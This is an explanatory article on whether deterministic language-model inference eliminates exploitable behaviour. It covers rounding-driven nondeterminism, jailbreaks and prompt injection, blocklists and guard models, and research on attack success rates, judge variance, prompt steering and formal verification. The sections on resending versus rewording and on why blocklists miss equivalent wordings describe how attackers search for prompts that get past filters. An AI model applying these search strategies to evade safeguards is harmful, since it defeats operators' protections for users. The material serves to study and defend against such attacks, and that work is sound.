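# Can a fully deterministic language model still be exploited? Input filters and the limits of blocklists

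## What does it mean for a language model to be deterministic?

A large language model is a computer program that takes a piece of text, the prompt, and produces a continuation, which the user sees as an answer. Most models give different answers when asked the same question twice, but an operator can run one deterministically, so that the same input always produces the same output. Engineers value determinism because it lets them repeat a fault and test a repair. It might also seem to make a model safer, because if each prompt has exactly one answer, an operator could hope to find the prompts with bad answers, put them on a list and refuse them. Whether that hope is reasonable depends partly on where the variation in a model's answers comes from and how much of it engineers can remove.

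### From a prompt to a set of probabilities

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are often words or parts of words. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Advanced usage*, a token is roughly four characters of English, and the string "ChatGPT is great!" splits into six tokens, three of them for the word "ChatGPT". A model's vocabulary is the full set of tokens available to it. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why AI systems vary from run to run, puts the usual size at tens or hundreds of thousands.

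Training sets the model's weights, the stored numbers that govern every later calculation. After that they stay put, and a conversation does not alter them. To continue a text, the model converts the tokens so far into a list of numbers that represents the whole context. It then compares this list with a stored list for each token in the vocabulary, which gives every token a score, called a logit. A formula known as softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

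pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, and T is the temperature, a positive number the operator can set. This calculation involves no randomness. Training often does, for instance by zeroing some of the model's internal values at random, but engineers normally switch that off once the model is in service. The weights therefore define a fixed function from a prompt to a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

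### Where chance enters

The model still has to select one token. Hydari and Iqbal give the example of a customer-support assistant with a vocabulary of four tokens, each standing for an action, with logits of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. The temperature changes how evenly the softmax formula spreads probability over the four tokens.

| Action | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1.0 | Temperature 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
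| Look up the order | 0.869 | 0.637 | 0.453 |
| Escalate the case | 0.087 | 0.202 | 0.255 |
| Ask for clarification | 0.043 | 0.142 | 0.214 |
| Deny the request | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.079 |

Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step, so here it always looks up the order. Its other name is temperature zero, because the top token's share approaches one as T shrinks. (The formula cannot take T = 0, which would mean dividing by zero. Software usually treats that setting as an instruction to pick the top token.)

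Sampling, by contrast, picks a token at random in proportion to its probability. One simple method lays the probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1. At temperature 1.0, "look up the order" covers the stretch from 0 to 0.637 and "escalate the case" the stretch from 0.637 to 0.839. The program generates a random number between 0 and 1. If the number is 0.70, the program picks "escalate the case".

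Even this draw is rarely random in a strict sense. It comes from a pseudo-random number generator, a deterministic algorithm whose output looks random. The generator starts from a number called the seed, and an operator who reuses the seed gets the same draws in the same order. Sampling with a known seed is therefore also a fixed function of the prompt and the seed.

If the same start always gives the same first token, it also gives the same whole answer, because the program appends each token to the prompt and runs the model again on the longer text. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) turns this reasoning into a formal proof for a serving engine, the software that runs a model for many users at once. It calls such a system deterministic if, with the model and its deployment held fixed, requests with the same prompt and the same initial sampler state always produce bit-for-bit identical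 logits at each position in the answer. The tokens are then identical too.

### Why temperature zero still varies

Commercial providers offer a weaker guarantee. OpenAI lets developers set a seed to get "(mostly) deterministic" outputs, and reports a fingerprint of its backend configuration so that they can tell when the system has changed. In a companion guide, *reproducible outputs with the seed parameter*, OpenAI warns of a small chance that answers will differ even when the seed, settings and fingerprint all match. Microsoft gives developers a similar warning in *reproducible output*.

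The cause is that computers round when they add, so the order of addition can change the total. Floating-point numbers, the usual format for this kind of work, keep only a limited number of significant digits. Suppose a machine keeps three digits and has to add 1000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1000 + 4, it gets 1004, which rounds to 1000, and the second 4 disappears in the same way. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and 1008 rounds to 1010. Both totals are correct by the machine's rules. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by Horace He, demonstrates the effect with eight numbers that produced 102 different sums when added in shuffled orders.

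Such differences are usually too small to change which token ranks first, but they can change it when two tokens are nearly tied. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a recipe that calls for sugar, flour and one more ingredient. The model assigns a probability of 0.500 to "eggs" and 0.499 to "butter", a gap of only about 0.002 in logits. Many servers compute in a 16-bit format that keeps between two and three significant decimal digits, so a different order of additions can easily reverse the two. Greedy decoding then writes "butter", every later token follows from a different text, and the recipes diverge. A fixed seed doesn't prevent this, because the boundaries on the line from 0 to 1 also shift slightly, and a draw close to one of them can land on the other side.

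He rejects the common explanation that the order changes between two runs of the same prompt because the many processor cores on a graphics chip (GPU) finish their work in an unpredictable sequence. Multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU gives identical bits each time, and the pass through a language model normally contains no operation whose result depends on which core finishes first.

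The answer to a request can vary with other people's traffic. A server groups requests that arrive together into a batch, because processing them together is much more efficient than handling them one at a time. The small programs that perform each operation, called kernels, adapt to the batch size. With many requests, a kernel may give each sum to one core, which adds the terms in sequence. With few requests, some cores would be idle, so the kernel splits a sum into parts, hands them to several cores and combines the partial results, which changes the order of the additions. The server as a whole may still be deterministic, in that the same complete set of requests yields the same set of answers, but an individual user controls only one of those requests and sees its answer vary.

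He sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero to a Qwen3 model with 235 billion weights and let each answer run to 1,000 tokens. The model produced 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City", and the answers split further after that.

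The remedy was to make the kernels batch-invariant, so that the additions for each request happen in the same order whatever else is in the batch. This meant changing the kernels for normalisation, matrix multiplication, and attention, which combines information from earlier tokens. For matrix multiplication, He used one kernel configuration for all batch sizes, which was about 20% slower than the standard library. Attention was harder because the text it adds over grows with the answer. He split the sum into parts of a fixed size instead of a fixed number of parts, so 1,000 stored entries always split into three groups of 256 and one of 232. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical.

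Making the server deterministic slowed it down. In a separate test on a smaller model, a standard server produced 1,000 short answers in 26 seconds, the first deterministic version took 55 seconds, and a version with better attention code took 42. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes the last figure as a 61.5% loss of throughput, but that is the increase in time, and throughput fell by roughly 38%. The slowdown has since shrunk. Within weeks the developers of SGLang, a widely used serving engine, had built on the kernels, as LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) records. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) observed that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, and that the problem is how the engine chooses among them. By fixing that choice in advance, they kept the time per token at 1.04 to 1.17 times the normal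 figure, against 1.67 to 10.3 times for the deterministic modes of SGLang and a second engine, vLLM. In their tests of ordinary serving, a change in server load alone changed the answers to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems.

Besides batch size, a user's answer can also depend on how the server cuts long prompts into chunks and reuses stored work from earlier requests. Qin and colleagues tested the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang against changes in all three. On a Llama model, three of the four configurations they tried matched in every comparison. On a Gemma model, all four produced some mismatched logits in every category. A mismatch in the last bits may not change any token, and Qin and colleagues say it is not necessarily a bug, but it means that "deterministic mode" does not guarantee identical logits. Their own engine matched in all 5,488 comparisons, but it ran more slowly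 than vLLM or SGLang in default mode.

Determinism also depends on hardware. *DiFR* (2025) notes that batch-invariant kernels give identical results only while the model, software and device stay the same. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that changing the number or version of GPUs could change a model's responses significantly, especially in reasoning models, because an early rounding difference can grow over their long chains of intermediate steps.

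Bit-for-bit repeatability is therefore achievable, but mostly for whoever runs the servers. A customer who rents access may not even be able to set the temperature. Anthropic returns an error if a request to Claude Opus 4.7 or 4.8 sets a temperature other than the default. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*, requests that set the temperature can also fail on Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October 2026.

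### Same bits, same odds, same meaning

People who ask for a deterministic model want different things. Joshi and colleagues, who argue against making determinism the default, distinguish three goals that are easy to confuse.

Bitwise determinism is the strictest form of determinism. Every run on the same input produces identical output, and the numbers computed to produce it are identical too. This is the goal of the work on kernels.

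Distributional reproducibility requires only that the probability of each output stay the same. In the customer-support example at temperature 1.0, about 202 runs in 1,000 should escalate the case, both today and next month on other machines. No single run is predictable, but measurements over enough runs will be consistent.

Semantic stability means that an answer keeps the same meaning from run to run, even if the wording changes. A shop's chatbot that gives the opening hours as "9 to 5" on one run and "from nine until five" on the next lacks bitwise determinism, but customers get the same information. Joshi and colleagues extend this goal to small changes in the prompt, so a rephrased question should also get an answer with the same meaning.

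Bitwise determinism means that repeated runs of the same prompt produce identical output. It does not constrain how the model responds to a slightly different prompt. A fully deterministic model can answer a question correctly every time, yet fail every time if two words in the question are swapped. Determinism also doesn't guarantee that an answer is right. Qin and colleagues point out that a system may satisfy their definition and still depart from what the model should have computed.

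### Attacks and filters

An exploitable behaviour is an output or action that the operator forbids and that an outsider can bring about by choosing the input. For example, a bookshop's assistant that must never reveal how a novel ends has an exploitable behaviour if some wording gets it to reveal an ending.

In a jailbreak, a user's prompt gets a model to produce something its developer forbids. In a prompt injection, a third party places text that redirects the model in material the model reads. If the bookshop's assistant reads customer reviews before it answers, a reviewer could do this, and the person asking the question might not know.

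Operators respond with checks outside the model. An input filter examines the prompt before the model reads it, and an output filter examines the answer before the user receives it. The simplest filter is a blocklist, a finite list of words, tokens, strings or patterns that the operator refuses. The bookshop might refuse every prompt that contains the word "ending". A guard model is a second model trained to classify text, for example as allowed or forbidden. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, Opus 5.5 comes with such classifiers for biology and cybersecurity, and a declined request returns a refusal that names the policy area.

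Both the bookshop and an attacker can rely on a deterministic model's unchanging answers. For the bookshop, each blocklist entry corresponds to an answer that will never change, so a blocklist seems well suited to such a model. But an exploit also works reliably once somebody has found it, which Joshi and colleagues count against determinism.

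## Does removing randomness remove exploitable behaviour?

Removing randomness does not remove exploitable behaviour. A deterministic model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, but that answer may be one the operator forbids. Determinism does change how an outsider has to search for a prompt that produces a forbidden answer, and it makes repairs easier for the operator.

### What the operator gains

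With a deterministic model, a developer who hears that the assistant revealed an ending can send the same prompt and see the same answer. A sampled model might refuse instead, and the developer could not tell whether the fault was gone or had just not appeared that time. After fixing the fault, the developer can add the prompt to a regression suite, a collection of past failures that engineers rerun after every change. Even Joshi and colleagues accept that regression testing and exact replay of past incidents need determinism.

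Determinism also makes it pointless to resend a refused prompt, whereas each click of a "regenerate" button on a sampled model gives the user another chance at a different answer. A prompt that passed its test on a deterministic model will keep passing.

Both gains last only as long as the model stays exactly the same. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, compared three small chat models with compressed copies that store each weight in fewer bits. When Kaya regenerated 100 answers from unchanged weights, the text was identical every time in both models checked. Kaya then sent 562 harmful requests to each original and its 8-bit copy, starting each reply with the first eight tokens of a compliant answer to see whether the model would continue it. The 8-bit copies predict ordinary text almost exactly as well as the originals, but on the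 Llama model an AI judge's verdict changed for 10.1% of the requests, or about 57. Roughly 25 answers turned harmful and 32 turned harmless, so the overall rate of harmful answers fell by 1.2 points, which was not statistically significant.

An operator who looked only at the total would see no change, although about two dozen prompts that used to pass would now fail. Compression to 4 bits roughly doubled the number of changed verdicts and sometimes changed the total as well. In a separate test on 400 jailbreak prompts, the Llama model's compliance rate fell from 45.0% to 34.8%. Retraining also changes the weights, so a developer who fixes one failure by retraining has to run the whole suite again.

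### Resending and rewording

Suppose the bookshop's assistant samples its answers, and each answer has a 1% chance of revealing the ending, whatever the wording. A single try comes to nothing with probability 0.99. A hundred independent tries all come to nothing with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, which is about 0.366, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.634, or about 63%.

An attacker needs 69 tries for even odds and 299 for a 95% chance.

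Now suppose the operator makes the assistant deterministic, and 1% of the wordings an attacker might use reveal the ending every time. Resending a failed wording is useless, but the attacker can replace the sampler's randomness by picking wordings at random. Each pick has a 1% chance of revealing the ending, so a hundred independent picks again give a 63% chance that at least one does.

| What the attacker does | Sampled: every wording fails 1% of the time | Deterministic: 1% of wordings always fail |
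|---|---|---|
| Sends one random wording once | 1% | 1% |
| Sends one random wording 100 times | 63% | 1% |
| Sends 100 random wordings once each | 63% | 63% |
| Reuses a wording that has already worked | 1% | 100% |

The second row shows the security benefit of determinism, and the fourth shows the drawback. Once someone posts a working question online, any reader can use it to get the ending from the deterministic assistant on the first try. On the sampled assistant, the posted question is no more likely to work than any other wording.

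### Unequal odds

The 63% figure is based on the assumption that every try carries the same risk and that a failed try doesn't change the odds of the next. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) found that the risk differs a great deal between real prompts. Larsen gave 876 harmful requests to four models with 7 to 12 billion weights. Each model answered each request 20 times, with five seeds at each of four temperatures, for 70,080 answers in all. A judge model sorted the answers into refusals, partial answers and full compliance.

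Llama 3.1 8B gave the same kind of answer all 20 times for 68% of the requests. Its answers to the rest varied, most of all where the rules are unclear. For 112 requests about copyrighted material, an average of 57% of the answers to each request fell into that request's most common category, compared with 99% for 15 requests about self-harm.

Resending the same prompt is less effective when some wordings are riskier than others. Suppose nine wordings in ten never reveal the ending and the tenth reveals it 10% of the time, so the average risk is still 1%. An attacker who picks one wording and sends it 100 times will almost certainly succeed if it is a vulnerable one and will never succeed otherwise. The overall chance of success is therefore about 10%, compared with 63% if every wording carried the same 1% risk. An attacker who picks a new wording each time still has a 1% chance per try,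 and so a 63% chance over 100 tries. For a given average risk, resending does no better than independent rewording and usually does worse. Determinism only prevents attackers from gaining by resending, so it is less useful as a defence when wordings differ in risk.

Rewording is limited because similar wordings tend to get similar responses. If 100 wordings fall into ten groups of ten, and the wordings in each group all succeed or all fail, the attacker effectively has ten tries, and the chance of success drops to 9.6%. But an attacker can do better than picking wordings at random by learning from each answer. A deterministic model makes this easier in one respect, because when two wordings get different answers, the wording must be the cause. Operators can limit the number of tries against either kind of model by banning accounts after repeated refusals.

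The 1% figure also depends on who writes the prompts. An operator may find that 1% of its ordinary customers' questions go wrong, but attackers write different prompts, and a much higher share of those may go wrong.

### Seeds, temperature and refusal

In Larsen's experiment, a single answer matched the verdict from many answers 92.4% of the time when Larsen pooled the four temperatures, so about one single-answer test in thirteen was misleading. At a fixed temperature, agreement ranged from 94.2% at temperature 1.0 to 97.7% at temperature zero.

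Lower temperatures made the decisions more consistent. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share of requests on which at least one of the five seeds gave a different verdict fell from 23.6% at temperature 1.0 to 5.1% at zero. For the other three models, it was between 4.9% and 12.0% at zero. Greedy decoding ignores the seed, so Larsen suspects that the remaining variation comes from the rounding differences that also make outputs vary on ordinary servers. On such a server, resending a refused prompt has a small chance of working even at temperature zero. But some of the changes are only between a refusal and a partial answer, and the count depends on the judge. For the same Llama answers, pooled over all temperatures, the verdict changed on 32% of requests with one judge model and 27.3% with another.

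Steadier decisions were not safer. Llama 3.1 8B complied least often at temperature 1.0, in 3.0% of its answers, perhaps because more of its text was incoherent there. Other studies report effects in both directions. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) compared temperatures of 0 and 0.7 and found that Llama-based models were always more harmful at 0.7, while Mistral-based models showed no discernible difference. In an example from *Q-resafe* (2025), lowering the temperature from 0.9 to 0.7 turned a refusal into a harmful answer.

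*The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment* (Prasad and Pal, 2026) reports the largest of these experiments. It tested nine models at three levels of numerical precision and six temperatures between zero and 1.0, for a total of 161 configurations and about 322,000 answers, with six other models as judges. The main measure was the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that succeed under a stated test. At temperature 1.0, the paper's measure of flipped decisions reached 53.0%, even where the average attack success rate had changed only modestly, because flips in opposite directions cancel out in the average, as they did in Kaya's 8-bit copies. Compression and temperature did not systematically worsen each other's effects, and 4-bit compression left the attack success rate unchanged or lower in seven of the nine models. In the weakest model,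 SmolLM3-3B, the rate rose from 18.5% to 36.0%.

Based on these experiments, an operator has good reason to expect more consistent answers at a lower temperature, but little reason to expect more refusals. Most of the models tested were small open models, so the exact rates may not carry over to the largest commercial systems.

### What a single greedy answer misses

Joshi and colleagues go further, arguing that testing a model with greedy decoding creates an "illusion of robustness". They apply the repeated-attempts formula to one prompt at a time. If a sampled answer to that prompt is harmful with probability q, then k independent samples include at least one harmful answer with probability 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ. Greedy decoding shows only one answer, which can be harmless even when q is large. In one of their examples, the greedy answer to a jailbreak prompt was safe, but three of 16 sampled answers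 were harmful. At that rate, a new batch of 16 samples would include a harmful answer about 96% of the time.

The next experiment compares seven models on jailbreak prompts. In the "eight samples" column, a prompt counts as a success for the attacker if any of the eight answers is harmful.

| Model | Greedy | Eight samples | Gap in points | Share of eight-sample risk that the greedy test misses |
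|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 60% | 75% | 15 | 20% |
| Vicuna-7B | 52% | 70% | 18 | 26% |
| Mistral-7B | 30% | 55% | 25 | 45% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 19% | 45% | 26 | 58% |
| Mixtral-8×7B | 13% | 40% | 27 | 68% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6% | 32% | 26 | 81% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 3% | 28% | 25 | 89% |

A greedy test can badly understate the risk of a product that samples. But Joshi and colleagues go further than the figures support when they write that the gap grows with capability and that stronger models can hide fatter harmful tails. The gap is between 25 and 27 points for five of the seven models. The last column keeps rising because the greedy rate falls while the gap stays about the same. The models that do better on the greedy test are also safer when sampled eight times.

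The table also compares one greedy answer with the worst of eight sampled ones, which mixes the effects of randomness and seven extra tries. According to a caption elsewhere in the paper, many models score close to zero when they give a single sampled answer, which suggests that the extra tries account for most of the gap.

The same numbers favour determinism if the operator actually serves greedy answers. With DeepSeek-R1-Distill, 3% of the prompts would work and resending the others would achieve nothing, whereas an attacker with eight samples per prompt would succeed on 28%. The greedy test is misleading if the operator deploys the model with a different setting. Even when the settings match, the test covers only the wordings it includes.

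There are also reasons to be cautious about the numbers, and the table is best read as an illustration of the formula. Its caption attributes the pattern to "our simulations", and the safety experiments have no stated prompt count. Another caption places many models between 10% and 30% after 16 or 32 samples, but six of the seven models in the table are already above 30% after eight, and taking more samples cannot lower the chance of finding a harmful one.

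Joshi and colleagues claim that a known exploit works reliably on a deterministic model. No experiment in the safety section tests this, but it follows from the definition of a deterministic model, provided the build stays the same.

### The judge's dice

Even when the model's answers are fixed, the measured attack success rate can change between runs, because the judge that scores the answers may sample its verdicts. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), researchers at Qualcomm, give the example of ten answers, of which seven are clearly harmful and three are borderline, with each borderline answer equally likely to be judged harmful or harmless. The judge may give a success rate of 100% on one run and 70% on the next, though the attack and the answers are the same.

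To measure this effect, they ran four automated attacks against five models of 1 to 70 billion weights and varied how many harmful verdicts the judge had to return for an attack to count as a success. Requiring ten out of ten instead of a single one lowered the attack success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points in all 11 combinations of attack, model and judge they tried. When they set the judge's temperature to zero, the number of verdicts made no difference, so the whole drop came from the judge's randomness. One attack scored 86% with the judge at temperature zero, but 32% with the judge at temperature 1.0 and ten harmful verdicts in a row required.

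The temperature of the attacked model mattered less. Raising it from 0 to 1.0 changed the success rate by at most 18 percentage points, in no consistent direction. These figures are rough because the test set had only ten prompts, so one changed verdict shifts a single run by ten points. The ranking of the attacks stayed the same throughout, which suggests that comparisons within one experiment are more reliable than comparisons between papers.

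In practice, an operator risks mistaking a lucky verdict from the judge for a successful repair. Running the judge at temperature zero avoids this, but the judge, like a model, can then repeat the same mistake every time. Kaya checked an AI judge against human labels and found that, for one model, the judge counted 21.1% of replies as harmful, compared with 38.3% under the human labels. Many of the disputed replies had started to comply just before they reached the length limit, and the judge tended to count only harmful content that was already in the reply.

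### Adding randomness on purpose

Some defences add randomness to make the system less predictable. The server can make several copies of the prompt, change each copy slightly at random, run the model on all of them and follow the majority of the outputs. An attack that depends on exact wording may work in only a few of the copies.

Voting helps if most altered copies break the attack. Suppose the attack still works on each copy with probability 0.3, independently of the rest. It then works on a majority of nine copies only 9.9% of the time. If the probability is 0.7, it works on a majority 90.1% of the time, which is worse than using a single altered copy. The operator also has to run the model nine times instead of once, and the random changes may spoil the answers to honest questions.

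A defence of this kind makes resending a prompt useful again. If each try has a 9.9% chance of success, an attacker who sends the same prompt 22 times has about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once. The operator could prevent this by deriving the random changes from the prompt itself, so that the same prompt always gets the same changes. The whole system would then be deterministic again, and the attacker would have to look for another wording.

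Random changes to a prompt don't reliably favour the defender. *Stochastic Monkeys at Play* (2024), which studied them as a means of attack, found that combining them with output sampling lowered the attack success rate overall, but one kind of change raised it for Llama 2, Llama 3 and Phi 3.

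## How many inputs lead to the same behaviour, and could they all be checked?

A deterministic model with a maximum prompt length amounts to a finite table, with one answer beside each prompt, so a complete blocklist exists in principle. The objection is that far too many prompts lead to the same behaviour for anyone to list them. Path multiplicity is a convenient label for this, though not an established term. Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

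1. There are too many possible prompts for anyone to check them one by one.
2. Many of those prompts lead to the same exploitable behaviour.
3. A blocklist of individual prompts can hold only a small share of them.
4. No cheap rule picks out the prompts that lead to the behaviour and lets ordinary prompts through.

If all four premises are true, any filter the operator has enough compute to run will either miss some harmful prompts or block many harmless ones. The premises about numbers are easy to defend, but they prove very little without the premise about low-compute rules.

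### Counting the prompts

If a vocabulary has 100,000 (10⁵) tokens and any of them can fill each position, there are (10⁵)²⁰ = 10¹⁰⁰ prompts of exactly 20 tokens, roughly the length of one English sentence. A blocklist with a billion entries covers at most 10⁹ / 10¹⁰⁰ = 10⁻⁹¹ of them. A computer that tested a billion prompts a second would need 10⁹¹ seconds to try them all, while the universe is about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old.

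Nearly all of these prompts are gibberish, so a fairer count starts from something a bookshop's customer might write: "Hello, I'm halfway through this novel and I can't wait. Could you tell me what happens on the last page?" The customer could replace eight phrases: "hello", "I'm halfway through", "this novel", "I can't wait", "could you", "tell me", "what happens" and "on the last page". With five choices for each, there are 5⁸ = 390,625 fluent wordings of the same request. Adding a second passage with as many options raises the count to about 153 billion. Spelling mistakes and other languages add more, and a model can also receive the same string split into tokens in different ways.

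Even if only 1% of the 390,625 wordings got the assistant to reveal the ending, there would still be about 3,900 prompts to block.

### What large numbers don't prove

The size of a set of prompts doesn't determine how short a rule for it can be. A list of 390,625 sentences would fit easily on a phone, but the operator doesn't need the list, because one pattern with eight slots and 40 phrases matches every wording. A rule that refuses any prompt containing the word "ending" covers infinitely many strings if prompts can be of any length.

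The argument therefore depends on the premise that no easily computed rule can identify the dangerous prompts. These prompts have the same effect on the model but may share no words. The pattern with 40 phrases fails when a customer asks for the ending in other words, such as "Does the heroine make it to the final chapter?"

A deterministic model allows one exact rule, which is to run the prompt and check the answer before delivering it. Since the answer never changes, the customer will get what the operator inspected. But this is an output filter, so it needs some way to recognise a forbidden answer, and a reply can reveal an ending in as many wordings as a question can ask for it. The premise about rules that take little computation is therefore a claim about how hard it is to recognise meaning or predict a model's behaviour, and counting strings can't settle it. Some researchers have tried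 to prove versions of this claim with cryptography and computability theory.

### Steering a model with a few tokens

In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) used control theory, the branch of engineering that studies how to steer a system with an input signal, to examine how much influence an outsider gains by choosing a model's input. They took a short passage of Wikipedia text and used automated search to find a prefix of up to ten tokens that would make the model output a chosen token right after the passage. Decoding was greedy, so the system was deterministic. They call a token reachable if such a prefix exists.

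| Target token | Share reached with ten tokens or fewer |
|---|---|
| The token that really came next in the text | Over 97% in all three models |
| One of the model's own 75 most likely next tokens | At least 85% in all three models |
| A token drawn evenly from the whole ranking, likely or not | 46% in Falcon-7b |

The 97% figure is the least surprising, because a model often already ranks the real next token highly. The 46% figure is better evidence of steering. Among the tokens the search reached, unlikely ones didn't need longer prefixes than likely ones, and a prefix of four tokens or fewer could make some of the least likely tokens the model's top choice. The true share of reachable tokens may be higher, since a failed search doesn't prove that no prefix exists.

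Bhargava and colleagues also proved a limit on how far a prefix can steer the output of attention, which mixes information from the prefix and the fixed text. If the fixed text moves the output too far from the target, no prefix of k tokens can correct it. But the deviation a prefix can correct grows in proportion to k, so this limit excludes fewer targets when prefixes are longer. The theorem covers a single attention layer, while a full model stacks many of them with other operations in between.

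The experiment shows that short inputs have a lot of influence, but it doesn't show whether many inputs lead to the same output, because the search stopped at its first success. Counting the possible inputs shows that, for at least one output, many do. Bhargava and colleagues give Falcon's vocabulary as 65,536 tokens, or 2¹⁶, which allows 2¹⁶⁰ prefixes of ten tokens. Greedy decoding assigns each prefix one of 2¹⁶ next tokens, so at least one token must follow from 2¹⁴⁴ prefixes or more, which is about 2 × 10⁴³. The count doesn't identify that token, and most exploitable behaviours take a whole answer, whereas the experiment tested a single token.

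### Routes inside the network

Different pathways inside the network can also produce the same behaviour. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a model with 7 billion weights as it completed 1,209 factual statements, such as which sport a named player plays. They disabled one layer at a time by replacing its output with its output from a different prompt. Then they compared the fall in the top answer's logit with the layer's normal direct contribution to that logit.

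When researchers disabled an attention layer in the middle of the network, changes in later layers made up for about 70% of the loss. Sometimes another attention layer contributed more than before, and some late layers that normally lower the top answer's logit lowered it less. Zeroing values at random during training would explain why a network learns to cope with missing parts, but this model wasn't trained that way.

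Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied what happens when attention heads, the smaller units that make up an attention layer, are removed. If a head normally adds 0.5 to the right token's logit, and removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the rest of the network has made up 0.3. They found such compensation in several families of models on ordinary text. It was incomplete and varied widely from prompt to prompt, and occasionally it overshot, so that the model did better without the head. Possibly 30% of the effect came from the normalisation step, which rescales the remaining signals and so can strengthen them without a backup component.

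Layers also counteract each other in intact models. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that in five of seven model families, a layer tends to reverse part of what the layer just before it wrote. The paper suggests that each layer adds candidate features and the next removes the unsuitable ones. This makes it harder to attribute a behaviour to one layer, but it isn't evidence of a backup route to the same behaviour.

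These findings matter to an engineer who wants to remove a behaviour by cutting out the part of the network that produces it, because other parts may partly take over. They don't affect how many prompts a blocklist must cover. A deterministic model performs exactly one computation for a given prompt, and an outsider can change the prompt but can't remove a layer. Internal redundancy is therefore weak support for the argument against blocklists, which has to rest on how many inputs lead to the same behaviour.

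### Different states, same answer

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, October 2025) proves that different prompts almost surely leave a model in different internal states. A function is injective if it never gives the same result for two different inputs. Here the result is the list of numbers that the model computes at the last token of the prompt and uses to predict the next one. This theorem might seem to contradict path multiplicity.

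The proof takes any two different prompts and treats the squared distance between their states as a function of the model's weights. The theorem assumes that the model's operations are real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness. The distance is therefore either zero for every choice of weights or zero only on a set so thin that randomly drawn weights have probability zero of landing on it. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first case by constructing one choice of weights that gives the two prompts different states. Training starts from random weights, which avoid the thin set, and the last step of the proof shows that gradient descent, the standard training method, cannot move them onto it.

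The experimental results were consistent with the theorem. Among 100,000 prompts, or about 5 billion pairs, no two produced the same state in any model tested. Compressing the weights to 8 or 4 bits did not create any matches.

Different states can still lead to the same behaviour, because picking a token discards most of the information in the state. Suppose the bookshop's assistant gives "yes" a logit of 2.5 and "no" a logit of 1.0 after one wording, and 2.4 and 1.1 after another. The states differ, but greedy decoding picks "yes" both times. If the chosen tokens also match at every later step, the two answers are identical.

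The theorem also treats the numbers in a state as exact, while real machines round them. A state in Llama 3.1 8B consists of 4,096 numbers, which at 16 bits each have at most 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible combinations. The model's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens allows more than 2⁶⁷⁰⁰⁰ prompts of 4,000 tokens, so some of those prompts must share a state. However, a random search would be very unlikely to find a pair that does.

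Injectivity makes it possible to recover a prompt from a model's internal states. Nikolaou and colleagues recovered the exact prompt from GPT-2's states in all 100 of their tests. Their method needs the states at every position in the prompt, not only the last, to find the one prompt that produced them. Someone writing a blocklist has to start from a kind of answer and find every prompt that leads to it, and the theorem doesn't help with that.

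### Proving something about every input

The strongest hope that determinism offers is a proof that the model, as a fixed function, never produces a forbidden output. Such a proof might not require checking every prompt, just as we can prove that squares of real numbers are never negative without checking every number. Computer scientists call this formal verification, and they have done it for small neural networks.

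*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) verified 45 networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network takes in five numbers describing the position and motion of two aircraft, and scores five possible instructions, such as "clear of conflict" or a strong right turn. Each contains 300 rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which leave a positive number unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. For any fixed choice of which units pass numbers on and which output zero, the network reduces to simple linear equations, but 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ such combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

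Their program, Reluplex, starts without deciding the condition of each unit and splits the problem into cases only when it has to. It proves a property by searching for an input that violates the property and showing that none exists. It proved that 42 networks never report "clear of conflict" in certain situations with another aircraft directly ahead, which took just under eight hours in total. Proving a different property, about distant and slower aircraft, took about 110 hours across 41 networks, and the program ran out of time on four more. In another test, Reluplex found an input on which a network gave inconsistent advice, confirming a fault that had also appeared in simulations.

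Katz and colleagues also proved that verifying such networks is NP-complete. A computer can quickly check a proposed solution to any problem in the class NP. Here a solution is an input that breaks the property, and checking it takes one run of the network. NP-complete problems are the hardest in the class, and no known method solves every case of them in a reasonable time. The proof turns 3-SAT, a standard logic puzzle, into a network and a property, so a fast verifier for all networks would also solve every such puzzle quickly.

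*Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) showed that the problem is this hard even for networks with just one layer. An input made of real numbers might need infinitely many digits, which would make it impossible to check quickly. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) supplied a bound on the input's length, which an earlier argument had lacked.

NP-completeness concerns the worst cases in a whole family of networks, so it doesn't show that any particular language model is impossible to verify. Reluplex succeeded on many real networks. The more immediate obstacles are that language models are vastly larger than the aircraft networks and contain operations that Reluplex was not built to handle.

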